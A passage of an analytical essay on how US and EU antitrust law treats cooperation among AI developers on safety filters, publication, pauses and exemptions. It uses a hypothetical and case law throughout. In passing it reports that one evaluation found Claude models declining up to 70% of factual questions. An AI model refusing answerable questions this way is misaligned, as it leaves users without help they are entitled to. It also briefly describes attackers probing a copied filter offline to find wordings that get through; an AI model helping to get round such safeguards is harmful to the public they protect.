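Developers have better arguments when a restraint supports useful joint work. In the engineers' case, the U.S. Supreme Court traced this idea to an English judgment of 1711 about a man who sold his bakery and promised not to compete with the buyer. The public lost a potential baker, but the promise was limited in area and time, and the business would have been harder to sell without it. American lawyers call such a promise an ancillary restraint, meaning a limit on competition that is reasonably necessary to a lawful joint project.

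If A, B and C set up a joint laboratory to build a better filter, they could probably agree not to sell the shared prototype during a two-month trial, because an early launch could spoil the results. They could not use the laboratory to justify switching off the filters they already have, since those can keep running during the trial.

Some restraints on competition make a product possible. In *Broadcast Music v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), composers sold broadcasters a single licence to a huge collection of their music at one price. The Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule against price fixing, partly because no composer could offer that licence alone. An AI equivalent might be a service that recognises an attacker who moves between A, B and C. The developers would have to agree on what to report to it and what to keep confidential.

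Other restraints help customers trust a product. In a footnote to the engineers' judgment, the court approved of marketing limits related to a product's safety if they reasonably serve the seller's main purpose of protecting the public or avoiding liability, and do not harm competition. The court cited *Tripoli v. Wella* (1970), in which a maker of hair products had stopped a wholesaler from selling its professional products to the general public. Similarly, A could forbid a cloud company to resell A's model without the filter. The case is weaker support for an agreement between competitors, because Wella was restricting sales of its own products and had not agreed with other manufacturers to make their products less safe.

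### Lawrence's argument about catastrophe

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the U.S. Justice Department's antitrust division, has defended safety agreements more broadly. According to Clubic, he wrote on LinkedIn in 2026 that agreements preventing a catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that other antitrust experts also think existing doctrines allow coordination to prevent such risks.

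Lawrence presumably reasons that a catastrophe would lead governments to shut down models and customers to abandon them, so an agreement that prevented it would leave more AI on the market in the long run. This argument has a legal advantage over the engineers' defence because it concerns output, which courts already consider, and a judge could accept it without deciding that competition is bad.

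This is hard to prove. In the earlier hypothetical market, customers spend $90 billion a year on frontier models. Suppose a joint restraint would reduce sales by 5% for one year, or $4.5 billion, and a catastrophe would halve sales for four years, or $180 billion. The restraint increases expected sales only if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by more than 2.5 percentage points (4.5 ÷ 180). No one can currently estimate that chance so precisely, and the companies that want the restraint would supply much of the evidence.

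The argument could also justify too many restraints. The engineers, for example, could have said that their ban on bidding increased demand for engineering because a collapsed bridge makes people reluctant to build new ones. A court would therefore probably require evidence linking a particular restraint to a particular danger, and a reason why each developer could not deal with that danger alone.

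John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that the developers who called for a slowdown in 2026 could have emphasised shared safety protocols instead and treated slower releases as a consequence. That approach fits the ancillary restraints doctrine better, because the restraint has to be secondary to the project it supports. But changing the description would not help if the protocols were in fact secondary to the slowdown.

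Lawrence's argument would not help A, B and C defend an agreement to leave out their filters. That agreement makes a catastrophe more likely, so by his reasoning it would tend to reduce output.

### The European routes

European law is more open to arguments about public benefits, but the companies must prove all four conditions of Article 101(3): the agreement contributes to progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and competition continues.

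The European Commission accepted such an argument from washing-machine makers in a decision published in 2000. They had agreed to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient machines, which removed some cheap models from the shops. The Commission found that buyers would save on electricity and that the benefits to society appeared to be more than seven times the extra purchase cost. The manufacturers could still compete on price and other features.

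An agreement by A, B and C not to sell unfiltered models resembles the one on washing machines, but its benefits would be harder to measure. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, benefits to the wider public count only if the buyers substantially overlap with the group that benefits or belong to it. A weapons filter protects buyers of AI models as well as other people, but the developers would still have to show that the buyers' share of the protection made up for the wrongly blocked requests.

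An agreement to leave the filters out would probably fail. The developers could describe cheaper and faster models as an improvement, but the restriction would not be indispensable, because each developer could make the same saving by leaving out its own filter.

A second route comes from the Court of Justice's 2002 judgment in *Wouters*. The Dutch bar had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants, because an accountant's duty to report on a client's finances could conflict with a lawyer's duties of independence and secrecy. The Court held that the ban restricted competition but did not violate what is now Article 101(1), because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), the Court applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules in sport.

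The companies must pursue a legitimate public aim and restrict competition no more than that aim requires. The Court applied this test strictly in *API* (2014), which concerned an Italian law under which a body made up mainly of industry representatives set minimum costs for road haulage. Italy argued that the minimum costs protected road safety, since hauliers who earn too little might neglect maintenance or drive too long. The Court found that nobody had shown this connection and that rules on working hours, rest and driver monitoring addressed the danger more directly. The safety argument failed, as it had in the engineers' case, but here the Court considered whether the restriction would make roads safer.

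The *European Superleague* judgment of December 2023 narrowed the *Wouters* exception considerably. The case concerned rules of the football bodies FIFA and UEFA that required organisers to get their approval for new competitions, without clear and fair criteria. The Court of Justice held that the exception is not available for a restriction by object, which companies can defend only under Article 101(3). An agreement to limit technical development, like the one between the German carmakers, would therefore probably fall outside the exception. It is also uncertain whether three companies could use an exception that the Court developed mainly for bodies that regulate a profession or a sport.

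An EU court would ask whether an agreement was indispensable, while an American court would ask only whether substantially less restrictive means would work. Developers who want an arrangement that is lawful in both places should look for the least restrictive one that deals with the danger. Three hard cases show what that could mean for A, B and C.

### When the filter is unproven and blocks legitimate users

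Suppose each developer receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its filter blocks 95% of the dangerous requests but also 1% of the harmless ones, so it blocks about 100,000 harmless requests a day to stop 95 dangerous ones. Each developer could reasonably keep working on the filter before using it.

This is still a reason for each developer to decide alone. B might find a way to cut the errors by 90%, or turn its filter on only for questions about dangerous pathogens. If B has promised to wait for A and C, its customers lose that improvement. The developers' argument that customers would regret buying the filter is also close to the argument the dentists lost.

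Under the least restrictive arrangement, the developers would share test data and agree on how to measure errors, while each set its own threshold and launch date. They could also run a joint service that verifies legitimate researchers, so that a vaccine laboratory approved once could ask any of the three models its questions. This would address the wrongful blocking directly and might let them use the filters sooner.

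### When publishing the design would help attackers

Keeping a filter's design secret can improve security. An attacker with a copy of the filter could try millions of wordings on a private computer until one got through. If the attacker had to try them on A's servers, A could notice and close the account. If A, B and C built a filter together, an agreement not to publish its design could therefore be a reasonable part of the project.

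The agreement should cover only details that would help an attacker. Customers can use a filter on A's servers without seeing how it works, so the need for secrecy does not justify refusing to sell it. That need also does not justify hiding the filter's test results, which hospitals need as much as the insurers needed X-rays.

The American agencies' 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information supports this division. According to Mondaq, the statement covered technical information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, rather than companies' output, costs and strategic plans, and does not necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate release dates. A, B and C could therefore rely on it when they exchange attack patterns, but not when they discuss who will switch on a filter in June.

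The least restrictive arrangement would keep only the exploitable details confidential, let independent researchers examine them under secure conditions, and require regular review of whether those details still need protection. Each developer would remain free to publish its separate work. D, the smaller rival, should be able to obtain the filter on the same security terms as the members.

### When the filter works only if everyone adopts it

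A safety technique might work only if several developers adopt it. For example, a warning that A sends about an attacker is useless if B and C cannot read it. The developers would need a common format and perhaps a common starting date. If the system does nothing until all three have joined, customers lose little when A waits for C.

The argument is weaker for an ordinary weapons filter. If only A uses one, some attackers will move to B or C, so the public gets less protection than if all three had filters. But A's filter still stops attackers who do not switch, and A may win customers who value it. A should therefore remain free to adopt a filter before the others do.

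The arrangement should therefore cover only the part that needs coordination. A, B and C could agree on a format for the warnings and a date by which each will be ready to receive them. They could let any developer start earlier or do more, and admit D if it meets the same security requirements. An independent technical body could check that each developer's system is ready without revealing that developer's costs or product plans to the others.

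Felstead describes a similar arrangement for pauses, in which each developer signs a separate contract with a common auditor that tests models and decides when a pause should begin. He considers it more defensible than a direct agreement between developers, but notes that one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output. An auditor that only coordinates when a warning system starts carries less of this risk, because it doesn't stop anyone from selling a model.

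If attackers really would get around any filter by switching to the one developer without it, the least restrictive answer might be a law that requires all developers to use filters from a certain date. Felstead points out that companies obeying a binding legal duty are plainly not conspiring. The law would also bind a developer that had refused to join an agreement between A, B and C.

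## The role of open publication

Once one competitor publishes a safety technique, the others cannot keep it from outsiders. Publication can therefore undo an agreement to hide or monopolise a technique, even if nobody proves the agreement existed. It does much less to counter an agreement to leave the technique unused.

### What happens when a developer publishes

If A publishes its weapons filter, including the design, training method, code and test results, then B, C and the smaller developer D can see how it works, and A loses any lead it had from secrecy. A also loses trade-secret protection for those details, because the law protects a trade secret only while it is secret.

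Outsiders can then check the filter. A university group could rebuild it, try requests that A never thought of, and report that it blocks too many questions from vaccine researchers. Until someone outside A repeats its tests, a bank or regulator has to largely trust A's results.

Publication can also block later patents, because a patent office grants a patent only for something new compared with what is already public, which lawyers call prior art. If C applied for a patent on the same filter a month after A's paper appeared, the paper should defeat the application. Companies sometimes publish an invention mainly to stop others from patenting it. This practice, called defensive publication, costs far less than getting a patent. Under the European Patent Convention, A's paper would generally count against A's own later application too, but American law gives inventors a year after their own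 disclosure to apply.

Defensive publication doesn't affect a patent that C applied for before the paper came out. C can also patent an improvement that the paper neither describes nor makes obvious.

Publishing a technique does not give anyone permission to use it. Patent offices publish patents, but a patent's owner can still exclude others from using the invention, usually for up to twenty years. If one company has patented its filter, another can read the paper but still needs a licence to use the filter. To end its exclusivity, the first company has to both disclose the technique and let others use it.

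Finally, publication shows customers and officials that the safeguard exists. A hospital can ask B why it offers nothing similar, and an EU official who has to judge whether C's methods reflect the state of the art can compare them with the published safeguard.

Publication doesn't force anyone to use the filter. B and C could read A's paper and agree to ignore it. Their agreement would be as open to challenge as before, and the paper would make it harder for them to claim they hadn't known how to build a filter. The carmakers in the smog case had free access to one another's patents under their cross-licence, and the government still accused them of agreeing on when to install the equipment.

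### Volvo's seat belt

Volvo's experience suggests that a free and effective safety device can spread slowly even when nobody has agreed to withhold it. Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed a belt with straps across the hips and chest that a driver could fasten with one hand. The first car with the belt as standard reached a Swedish dealer in August 1959. According to Volvo Cars' *Volvo's three-point safety belt turns 50*, the company took out an "open patent", which let anyone use the design for free.

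Sources differ on when Volvo opened the patent. Volvo Cars said in a 2009 press release that it made the patent available to all carmakers immediately. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* seems to place the decision around 1963, when the company began fitting the belts to all its cars. If the later date is right, Volvo had about four years in which it could have kept the design to itself.

Permission to use Volvo's seat belt design was not enough to persuade other carmakers or the public. Customers had found earlier belts awkward and were sceptical of the new one. Volvo compared the available belts in crash tests before launching its own in the United States in 1963. In 1967 it presented a study of a year's collisions involving its cars in Sweden, which found that the belt reduced injuries by about 50% to 60%. Volvo says the belt began to attract worldwide attention at that point.

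The company had an interest in telling the story this way, but carmakers and buyers plausibly needed evidence as well as a free design. If A published its filter's code, few developers might adopt it unless they knew how many dangerous requests it stopped and how often it annoyed legitimate users.

### SawStop's conditional pledge

While the Consumer Product Safety Commission was considering a rule to require blade-stopping technology on table saws, SawStop (2024) promised on 28 February 2024 to release U.S. Patent 9,724,840 to the public if the rule took effect. Its chief executive, Matt Howard, said opponents of the rule had named this patent as their main obstacle to offering safer saws.

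Two of the agency's commissioners doubted that the promise would free the technology for others to use. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) pointed out that SawStop owned more than 100 patents and had not committed to licensing the others on fair terms. In May 2024 the company sued another saw maker, Felder, over three SawStop patents. The commissioners expected a rule to cost consumers substantially more than SawStop had suggested in its testimony.

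The lawsuit supports their concern, though it does not show that every rival would have needed those three patents. The rule set a performance standard, a maximum cut of 3.5 millimetres when a test probe approached the blade at one metre per second, so a manufacturer could have met it with a different design. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports that Altendorf and Felder have introduced safety systems that work around SawStop's patents. However, SawStop had persuaded the U.S. International Trade Commission to block imports of a Bosch saw that dropped its blade with airbag technology, so a company planning a new design could not be sure that its saw would not be blocked too.

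The agency announced in August 2025 that it was abandoning the rule, and the withdrawal took effect on 29 September (Federal Register, 2025). The condition in SawStop's pledge was never met, so the pledge did not oblige the company to give up the patent.

The pledge could have served SawStop's interests as well as the public's. The company would have given up nothing unless the government first required its competitors to adopt similar technology, and even then it would have kept its other patents. If A promised to free one patent on its filter once a law made filters compulsory, D should ask whether it could build a filter without infringing any of A's remaining patents. A stronger pledge would take effect immediately, cover every patent of A's that D needs for the filter, and bind anyone who later bought those patents.

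### The tugs without radios

Publication can also make it harder for developers to defend themselves when somebody is hurt. In the classic case, two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed forecasts that should have led them to take shelter.

In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the tugs liable even though only one towing company supplied radios to its tugs and the others left the matter to their crews. A suitable radio was cheap, reasonably reliable and obviously useful. In a passage that Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* reproduces for economics students, Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually reasonable but does not decide what prudence requires, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting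 new and available devices. He added that some precautions are so important that nobody is excused for omitting them, even if everyone does.

A victim of an attack planned with B's model could use this reasoning against B. B could not escape liability for negligence just by showing that A and C had no filters either. The victim wouldn't have to prove an agreement, so the argument applies even if each developer left out its filter independently. A published filter with good independent test results would help the victim show that the filter was available and that B could have used it.

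Open publication reduces one possible benefit of joint withholding. SawStop argued that the saw makers could call its device unproven as long as none of them sold it. Under *The T. J. Hooper*, a court can decide that an industry should have adopted a device even if no company in it did.

Hand's remark about universal neglect went further than the case required, because some tugs did have radios. A radio already in use is better evidence than a filter described in a paper. The victim would still have to show that B owed a duty to people harmed by a user's crime, and that the filter would probably have stopped the crime. A finding of negligence would not prove a violation of Section 1 or Article 101.

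### Publishing, sharing in a group and secrecy

A could also share its filter only with B and C, or keep it entirely to itself. Each choice carries different risks.

| | Risk of excluding outsiders | Risk of exchanging commercial secrets | Help to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing to everyone | Low, if outsiders also have permission to use the technique | Low for a technical method, higher if the paper reveals future business plans | Potentially high for details of how a filter decides, low for overall test scores |
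| Sharing inside a group | High if most leading developers belong and D cannot join | High if engineers also discuss costs or launch dates | Lower than with publication, though each extra member could leak |
| Secrecy | High, but one developer may normally keep its own methods secret | None while developers say nothing to one another | Lowest at first, though fewer outsiders can find flaws for the developer to fix |

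Publishing information to everyone is usually the safest option under antitrust law. American courts do not treat every exchange of information as illegal, and making the information public often helps the parties' case. In *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Association v. United States* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a trade association to circulate statistics on average costs and past sales. The statistics did not reveal individual members' current prices, and many of the figures appeared in trade journals that customers could read.

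In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), by contrast, a federal appeals court let a case proceed in which an oil company employee alleged that fourteen companies had exchanged detailed salary information and used it to hold down pay. The court counted the secrecy of the information against the companies, because employees who could not see the figures could not use them to negotiate. Similarly, test results that A, B and C share only among themselves may help them judge how little safety they can offer, while published results help a hospital choose between them.

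Developers have to rely heavily on such cases because the U.S. agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*).

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines say that exchanging genuinely public information is unlikely to violate Article 101. Information is genuinely public only if customers and outside companies can obtain it about as easily and cheaply as the companies that exchange it. The Commission's 2011 guidelines gave the example of four petrol companies that told one another their current prices by telephone. Every station displayed its prices on a sign, but a motorist would have had to drive around the country to collect the same figures, so the information was not genuinely public.

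A free paper about A's filter would normally pass this test, but a private call in which A tells B and C which parts of the paper it will actually use, and when, would fail it. Publication doesn't automatically protect business plans. If A announced in its paper that it would leave its filter off until its rivals responded, the announcement could be an invitation to collude, because it concerns what A will do in the market. A can explain how the filter works without disclosing the filter's launch date or budget.

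Group sharing may still be the best choice for details that attackers could exploit, but it needs more care, with fair admission rules for D and a written limit on what the engineers discuss.

### What frontier developers publish

Outsiders cannot know what share of their safety techniques AI companies publish, because they cannot count the unpublished ones. The available studies therefore count papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 technical safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, or fewer than three a month for the three companies combined. Thirty-one were about better ways to use human feedback in training, and 19 were about interpretability, which tries to explain a model's internal workings. Ten were about making models behave reliably on unusual inputs, and only two were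 about removing dangerous abilities from a model.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition that included reliability and policy work, and found 383 papers from five companies between January 2020 and March 2025, compared with 795 from six American universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. But the companies' research concentrated on training and testing models before release. They published little about how their systems behaved once customers were using them, which is the kind of evidence that did most to promote Volvo's seat belt.

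*Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers at the conferences it studied in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Those papers came from all kinds of authors, so the growth does not show that frontier developers became more open. For AI research in general, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with an industry author at five conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen by 2024, although the remaining industry papers documented their methods better.

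The number of papers is also a poor measure of whether outsiders can check them. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), industry participants said they relied heavily on internal safety evaluations, which companies rarely share or open to outside scrutiny. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that frontier safety often reverses the usual machine learning custom of expecting fuller disclosure for more important claims.

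The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The rules reportedly made it harder to publish research that exposed weaknesses in the company's products or revealed commercially valuable techniques. The company replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

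The report did not say that safety papers were the main target, though a paper on a product's weaknesses could easily be a target. Nothing in it suggests an agreement with competitors. If Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to a six-month publication delay, each would have lost the freedom to publish first, and their agreement could have been joint withholding.

Developers can also release part of a technique. In January 2026, Anthropic researchers published the design of a cheaper weapons filter, which runs a light check on all conversations and a more thorough one on those that look suspicious. Competitors could copy the design without receiving Anthropic's trained filter. The same month, Anthropic released the constitution it uses in training Claude, which describes how the model should behave. A standard copyright waiver lets anyone reuse the text but does not cover patents.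 Anthropic offered the search tools it built for Project Glasswing only to security teams it trusted.

### Whether publication weakens the incentive to invest

Developers may invest less in safety techniques if they have to give them away. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list patents and secrecy among the ways a company can profit from being first, and note that latecomers can benefit from the leader's research without paying for it. Delaney and his co-authors add that some safety research also makes models more useful, so publishing it can help rivals commercially. For example, training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also made chatbots better at answering ordinary questions.

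The earlier example of the three developers shows how large the effect could be. A's filter costs $1 billion a year and brings in $1.8 billion a year in extra profit while no rival has one. Suppose B and C would need nine months to build a filter on their own but only four with A's paper. If A keeps the design secret, it earns an extra $1.35 billion in those nine months and finishes the first year $0.35 billion ahead. If it publishes at launch, it earns only $0.6 billion extra and finishes $0.4 billion behind. A company that had to publish immediately might therefore never launch the filter.

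A short delay solves the problem in this example. If A publishes five months after the launch, B and C still need four more months, so A keeps the same nine-month lead. D, which might never have managed to build a filter, also gets one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a theoretical model of competing developers, likewise finds that delaying publication gives the developer a head start as long as the delay. By this reasoning, a six-month embargo that one company chooses for itself might do more for safety than a duty to publish immediately.

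Publication can also increase the reward for being safe. Askell and colleagues explain that companies have a reason to spend too little on safety when customers cannot judge it. In the earlier example, a filter pays for itself only if, among buyers who care about filters, those who can tell which one is good account for at least about 56% of spending. Published tests could raise the share above that level. By publishing test results without revealing the design, A can gain this benefit and keep its lead.

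Researchers may also value the freedom to publish. Nolan reports that Google DeepMind's share of hires for research and advanced engineering in Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. The data company behind the figures thinks tighter publication rules may have contributed. But rivals were also offering large pay packages, and Google DeepMind was shifting its work towards products, so the figures cannot show how much the rules mattered.

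These replies concern a developer that decides for itself what to publish. If A, B and C promised one another to publish every future technique immediately, each could have less reason to invest, as happened with the carmakers' royalty-free cross-licence. A safer arrangement would let them publish jointly funded work and leave each free to decide whether to publish its own.

### Whether publication exposes defences

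A published design may help attackers get around a filter. Attackers and researchers have defeated many kinds of AI safeguards, so developers cannot dismiss the concern.

A well-known reply from encryption experts is that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Publishing the method lets many people look for faults, and the owner can replace a stolen key. A filter has no such key. Even if A publishes its training method but withholds the trained filter, an attacker with enough data and computing power might train a similar one and practise on it. The comparison therefore strongly supports inviting outside testing but only weakly supports publishing everything.

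How much to publish depends on the technique. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research relatively safe to publish, but think developers should sometimes withhold research on resisting deliberate attacks. When developers test for dangerous abilities, they may need to publish the scores but withhold the questions, because the questions could teach someone about weapons.

The danger of publishing can also fall over time. If A replaces its filter, the old design may no longer help anyone attack A's model, though it could still help someone attack D's if D has copied it. In that case, A should warn D before publishing and give it time to replace its filter too.

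## Lawful safety cooperation and the dispute over an exemption

If A warns D about a weakness in a filter they both use, two competitors are discussing their products, and their lawyers will want to know how far the discussion may go. Neither Section 1 nor Article 101 forbids the warning in itself. Several procedures and statutes can give developers more certainty, but none covers everything they might want to do. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked the U.S. government for an exemption, and most of the current and former officials who responded thought developers did not need one.

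### Asking the enforcers in advance

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue over a proposed arrangement. They describe their plan in writing before they carry it out and supply any documents the department asks for. The department may decline to give a view, and it publishes the request and its reply. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions, either from its commissioners or its staff.

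The protection is limited because the Justice Department can change its mind and its letter does not bind the FTC, the states or a customer who sues. Mondaq notes, however, that a court may find an agency's view persuasive. According to the online journal Just Security, both procedures often take months. That is too slow for developers who have just discovered that attackers can get past all their filters.

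Other companies can also learn from a letter what reassures officials. In 2020 the department reviewed a plan by Avanci, which offers a single licence to many owners' 5G patents. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) notes that the department found the plan unlikely to harm competition and treated each owner's freedom to license separately as a key safeguard. If A, B and C asked about a joint laboratory, it would presumably help that each could still use its own filter.

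Companies that wanted to withhold a safety technique would gain little from the procedure. If A, B and C described their laboratory but left out an agreement on launch dates, the letter would not cover the dates. If they disclosed the agreement, they would give the department evidence against themselves.

### Joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason rather than treat it as illegal per se. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful claimant can recover only its actual loss, plus interest and costs, instead of three times the loss.

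The government publishes the notice, which names the members and states the venture's purpose. One such notice helped make SawStop's vice president suspicious of the saw makers.

Felstead thinks well-drafted AI safety projects could qualify, because the Act covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. It also generally excludes agreements that stop a member from doing other research or from licensing inventions it made outside the venture, unless the venture needs the restriction to protect its confidential information.

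The Act would cover A, B and C's work on a shared filter, but these exclusions mean it would not cover a promise to leave their existing filters switched off. It also would not cover an understanding, like the cigarette makers', that each developer would avoid testing for dangerous abilities in its own laboratory. A claimant would still have to prove that those agreements were unlawful under the ordinary rules.

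### Information about threats

Developers can rely on the agencies' 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information without filing an application. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, notes that the agencies left the statement in force when they withdrew their broader guidelines. But it considers the statement out of date because the statement does not adequately cover jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) or harmful material planted in training data.

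The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers stronger protection because it exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose. It does not permit price fixing, boycotts or exchanges about future competitive plans. Felstead sees some merit in applying the Act to AI safety research but thinks Congress should remove the doubt about whether it applies. The Act's original term ended in September 2025, and it has since depended on short extensions.

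### Government-sponsored agreements and joint lobbying

The Defense Production Act lets the federal government sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors when it finds a threat to national defence, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. A federal official chairs the meetings, and the government keeps a full transcript. The Attorney General must also find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, unless they acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to help companies coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

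This may be the strongest existing protection for a joint slowdown, but developers cannot obtain it without the government's support. The protection could also cover some joint withholding. For example, officials might want A, B and C to keep a monitoring method out of commercial products so that foreign governments could not study it. The Attorney General would find it much harder to approve an agreement whose only purpose was to save the developers money.

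Companies don't need permission to lobby together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid railroads from campaigning jointly for laws that would hurt trucking companies. A, B and C may therefore together ask Congress to require filters, to reject such a requirement, or to exempt the companies from antitrust law.

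The protection doesn't cover what they do while they wait for an answer. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had refused to take new cases until the city raised their pay. The Court condemned the boycott under the per se rule, even though the lawyers were seeking a change in the law. A, B and C would have the same problem if they agreed to switch off their filters until Congress limited their liability for accidents.

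### Europe's research exemption

A 2023 European Commission regulation automatically exempts some research agreements from Article 101. Competitors qualify if their combined share of the relevant markets is no more than 25% when they sign. According to ICLE, companies get a two-year grace period if they later exceed the threshold. All parties to the agreement must have access to the final results. They lose the exemption if, for instance, they bar one another from doing independent research in the same field after the joint project ends.

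A, B and C supply most of their market, so they would exceed the threshold. They would have to assess for themselves whether their laboratory complies with competition law, using the Commission's 2023 guidelines, or ask for an informal guidance letter as APM Terminals did. Two small developers could use the exemption more easily, though they might have less money and fewer powerful models to study.

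The guidelines' chapter on sustainability agreements offers a useful model for a common safety standard. Competitors that agree on a standard are unlikely to violate Article 101 if the standard meets the usual conditions, such as open participation and fair access for outsiders, if members remain free to exceed it, and if they exchange only the sensitive information they need. Either the members must also together hold no more than 20% of the market, or the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality.

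The guidelines do not mention AI safety, and it is uncertain whether the Commission would treat it as part of sustainability. Even if it did, an agreement to withhold filters could not satisfy these conditions, because they require that members be free to do better, and a member with that freedom could deploy its filter immediately.

### The missing American guidelines

The United States has no current equivalent. Under their 2000 guidelines, the agencies would not normally challenge an agreement between competitors with a combined market share of 20% or less, unless it was illegal per se or plainly harmful. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, partly because they did not address newer technologies such as AI.

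In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should cover. They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). No replacement was known as of December 2026.

ICLE argues that most of the harm is invisible, because companies narrow, delay or abandon projects that nobody else hears about. This is plausible, but hard to measure for the same reason. ICLE wants the agencies to restore the 20% threshold and add a 25% threshold for research. Neither would help A, B and C, who would benefit more from examples of safety work that the agencies consider lawful at any market share.

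### What developers already do together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Just Security notes that no startups or smaller companies are members. If the Forum's warnings became essential for protecting a frontier model, an excluded developer could try to bring a boycott claim like the one D might make.

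OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also used the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", which means training a model on a stronger model's answers without permission. According to ICLE's description of an April 2026 Bloomberg report, the companies were unsure how much they could lawfully tell one another.

Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was open to "creative solutions" but declined to comment on this project. His caution was reasonable, because the members have a commercial reason to call their cooperation a safety measure. Distillation can spread dangerous abilities to developers with weak safeguards, but it also threatens the members' income.

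The 2025 evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic is a clearer example of cooperation that supports competition. Each company relaxed some safeguards around its publicly released models so the other could test them, and each published its findings in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

The results let customers compare the companies' models. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined fewer but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. An agreement to conceal such differences would make comparison harder and so reduce each company's reward for improving.

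Felstead suggests that the companies may have limited the exercise to released models because they feared antitrust scrutiny. They could also have wanted to protect trade secrets, since an unreleased model can reveal a great deal about its developer's plans. Clearer guidelines would remove the fear of scrutiny but not the concern about trade secrets.

### Amodei's request and the case for a pause

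Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 proposed three steps. In the first, developers would let independent evaluators work inside their companies, which Holland & Knight explain each developer can do on its own. In the second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on development. For instance, if a model could exploit software weaknesses at a certain rate, its developer would have to meet agreed safety requirements before training or releasing it further. Developers might also limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI. The third step would bring in non-democratic governments.

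The second step led Amodei to ask for legal protection. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". It is unclear how narrow this waiver would be. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes it as permission for competitors to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

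A waiver might allow A, B and C to discuss a cap on computing power but not to adopt one. Adopting the cap could then still violate Section 1. A waiver that also covered adoption would be much more valuable to them, but much riskier for competition.

Felstead had explained in June why developers might want the stronger protection. He considered a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If one developer's model fails, that developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have reduced the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

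Such a pause is hard to reconcile with the law because B needs to know that A has stopped. The developers therefore need firm commitments, notices, inspections and consequences for cheating, all of which would help a claimant prove an agreement. A voluntary pause creates less legal risk but may not happen. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, called on developers to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no developer paused.

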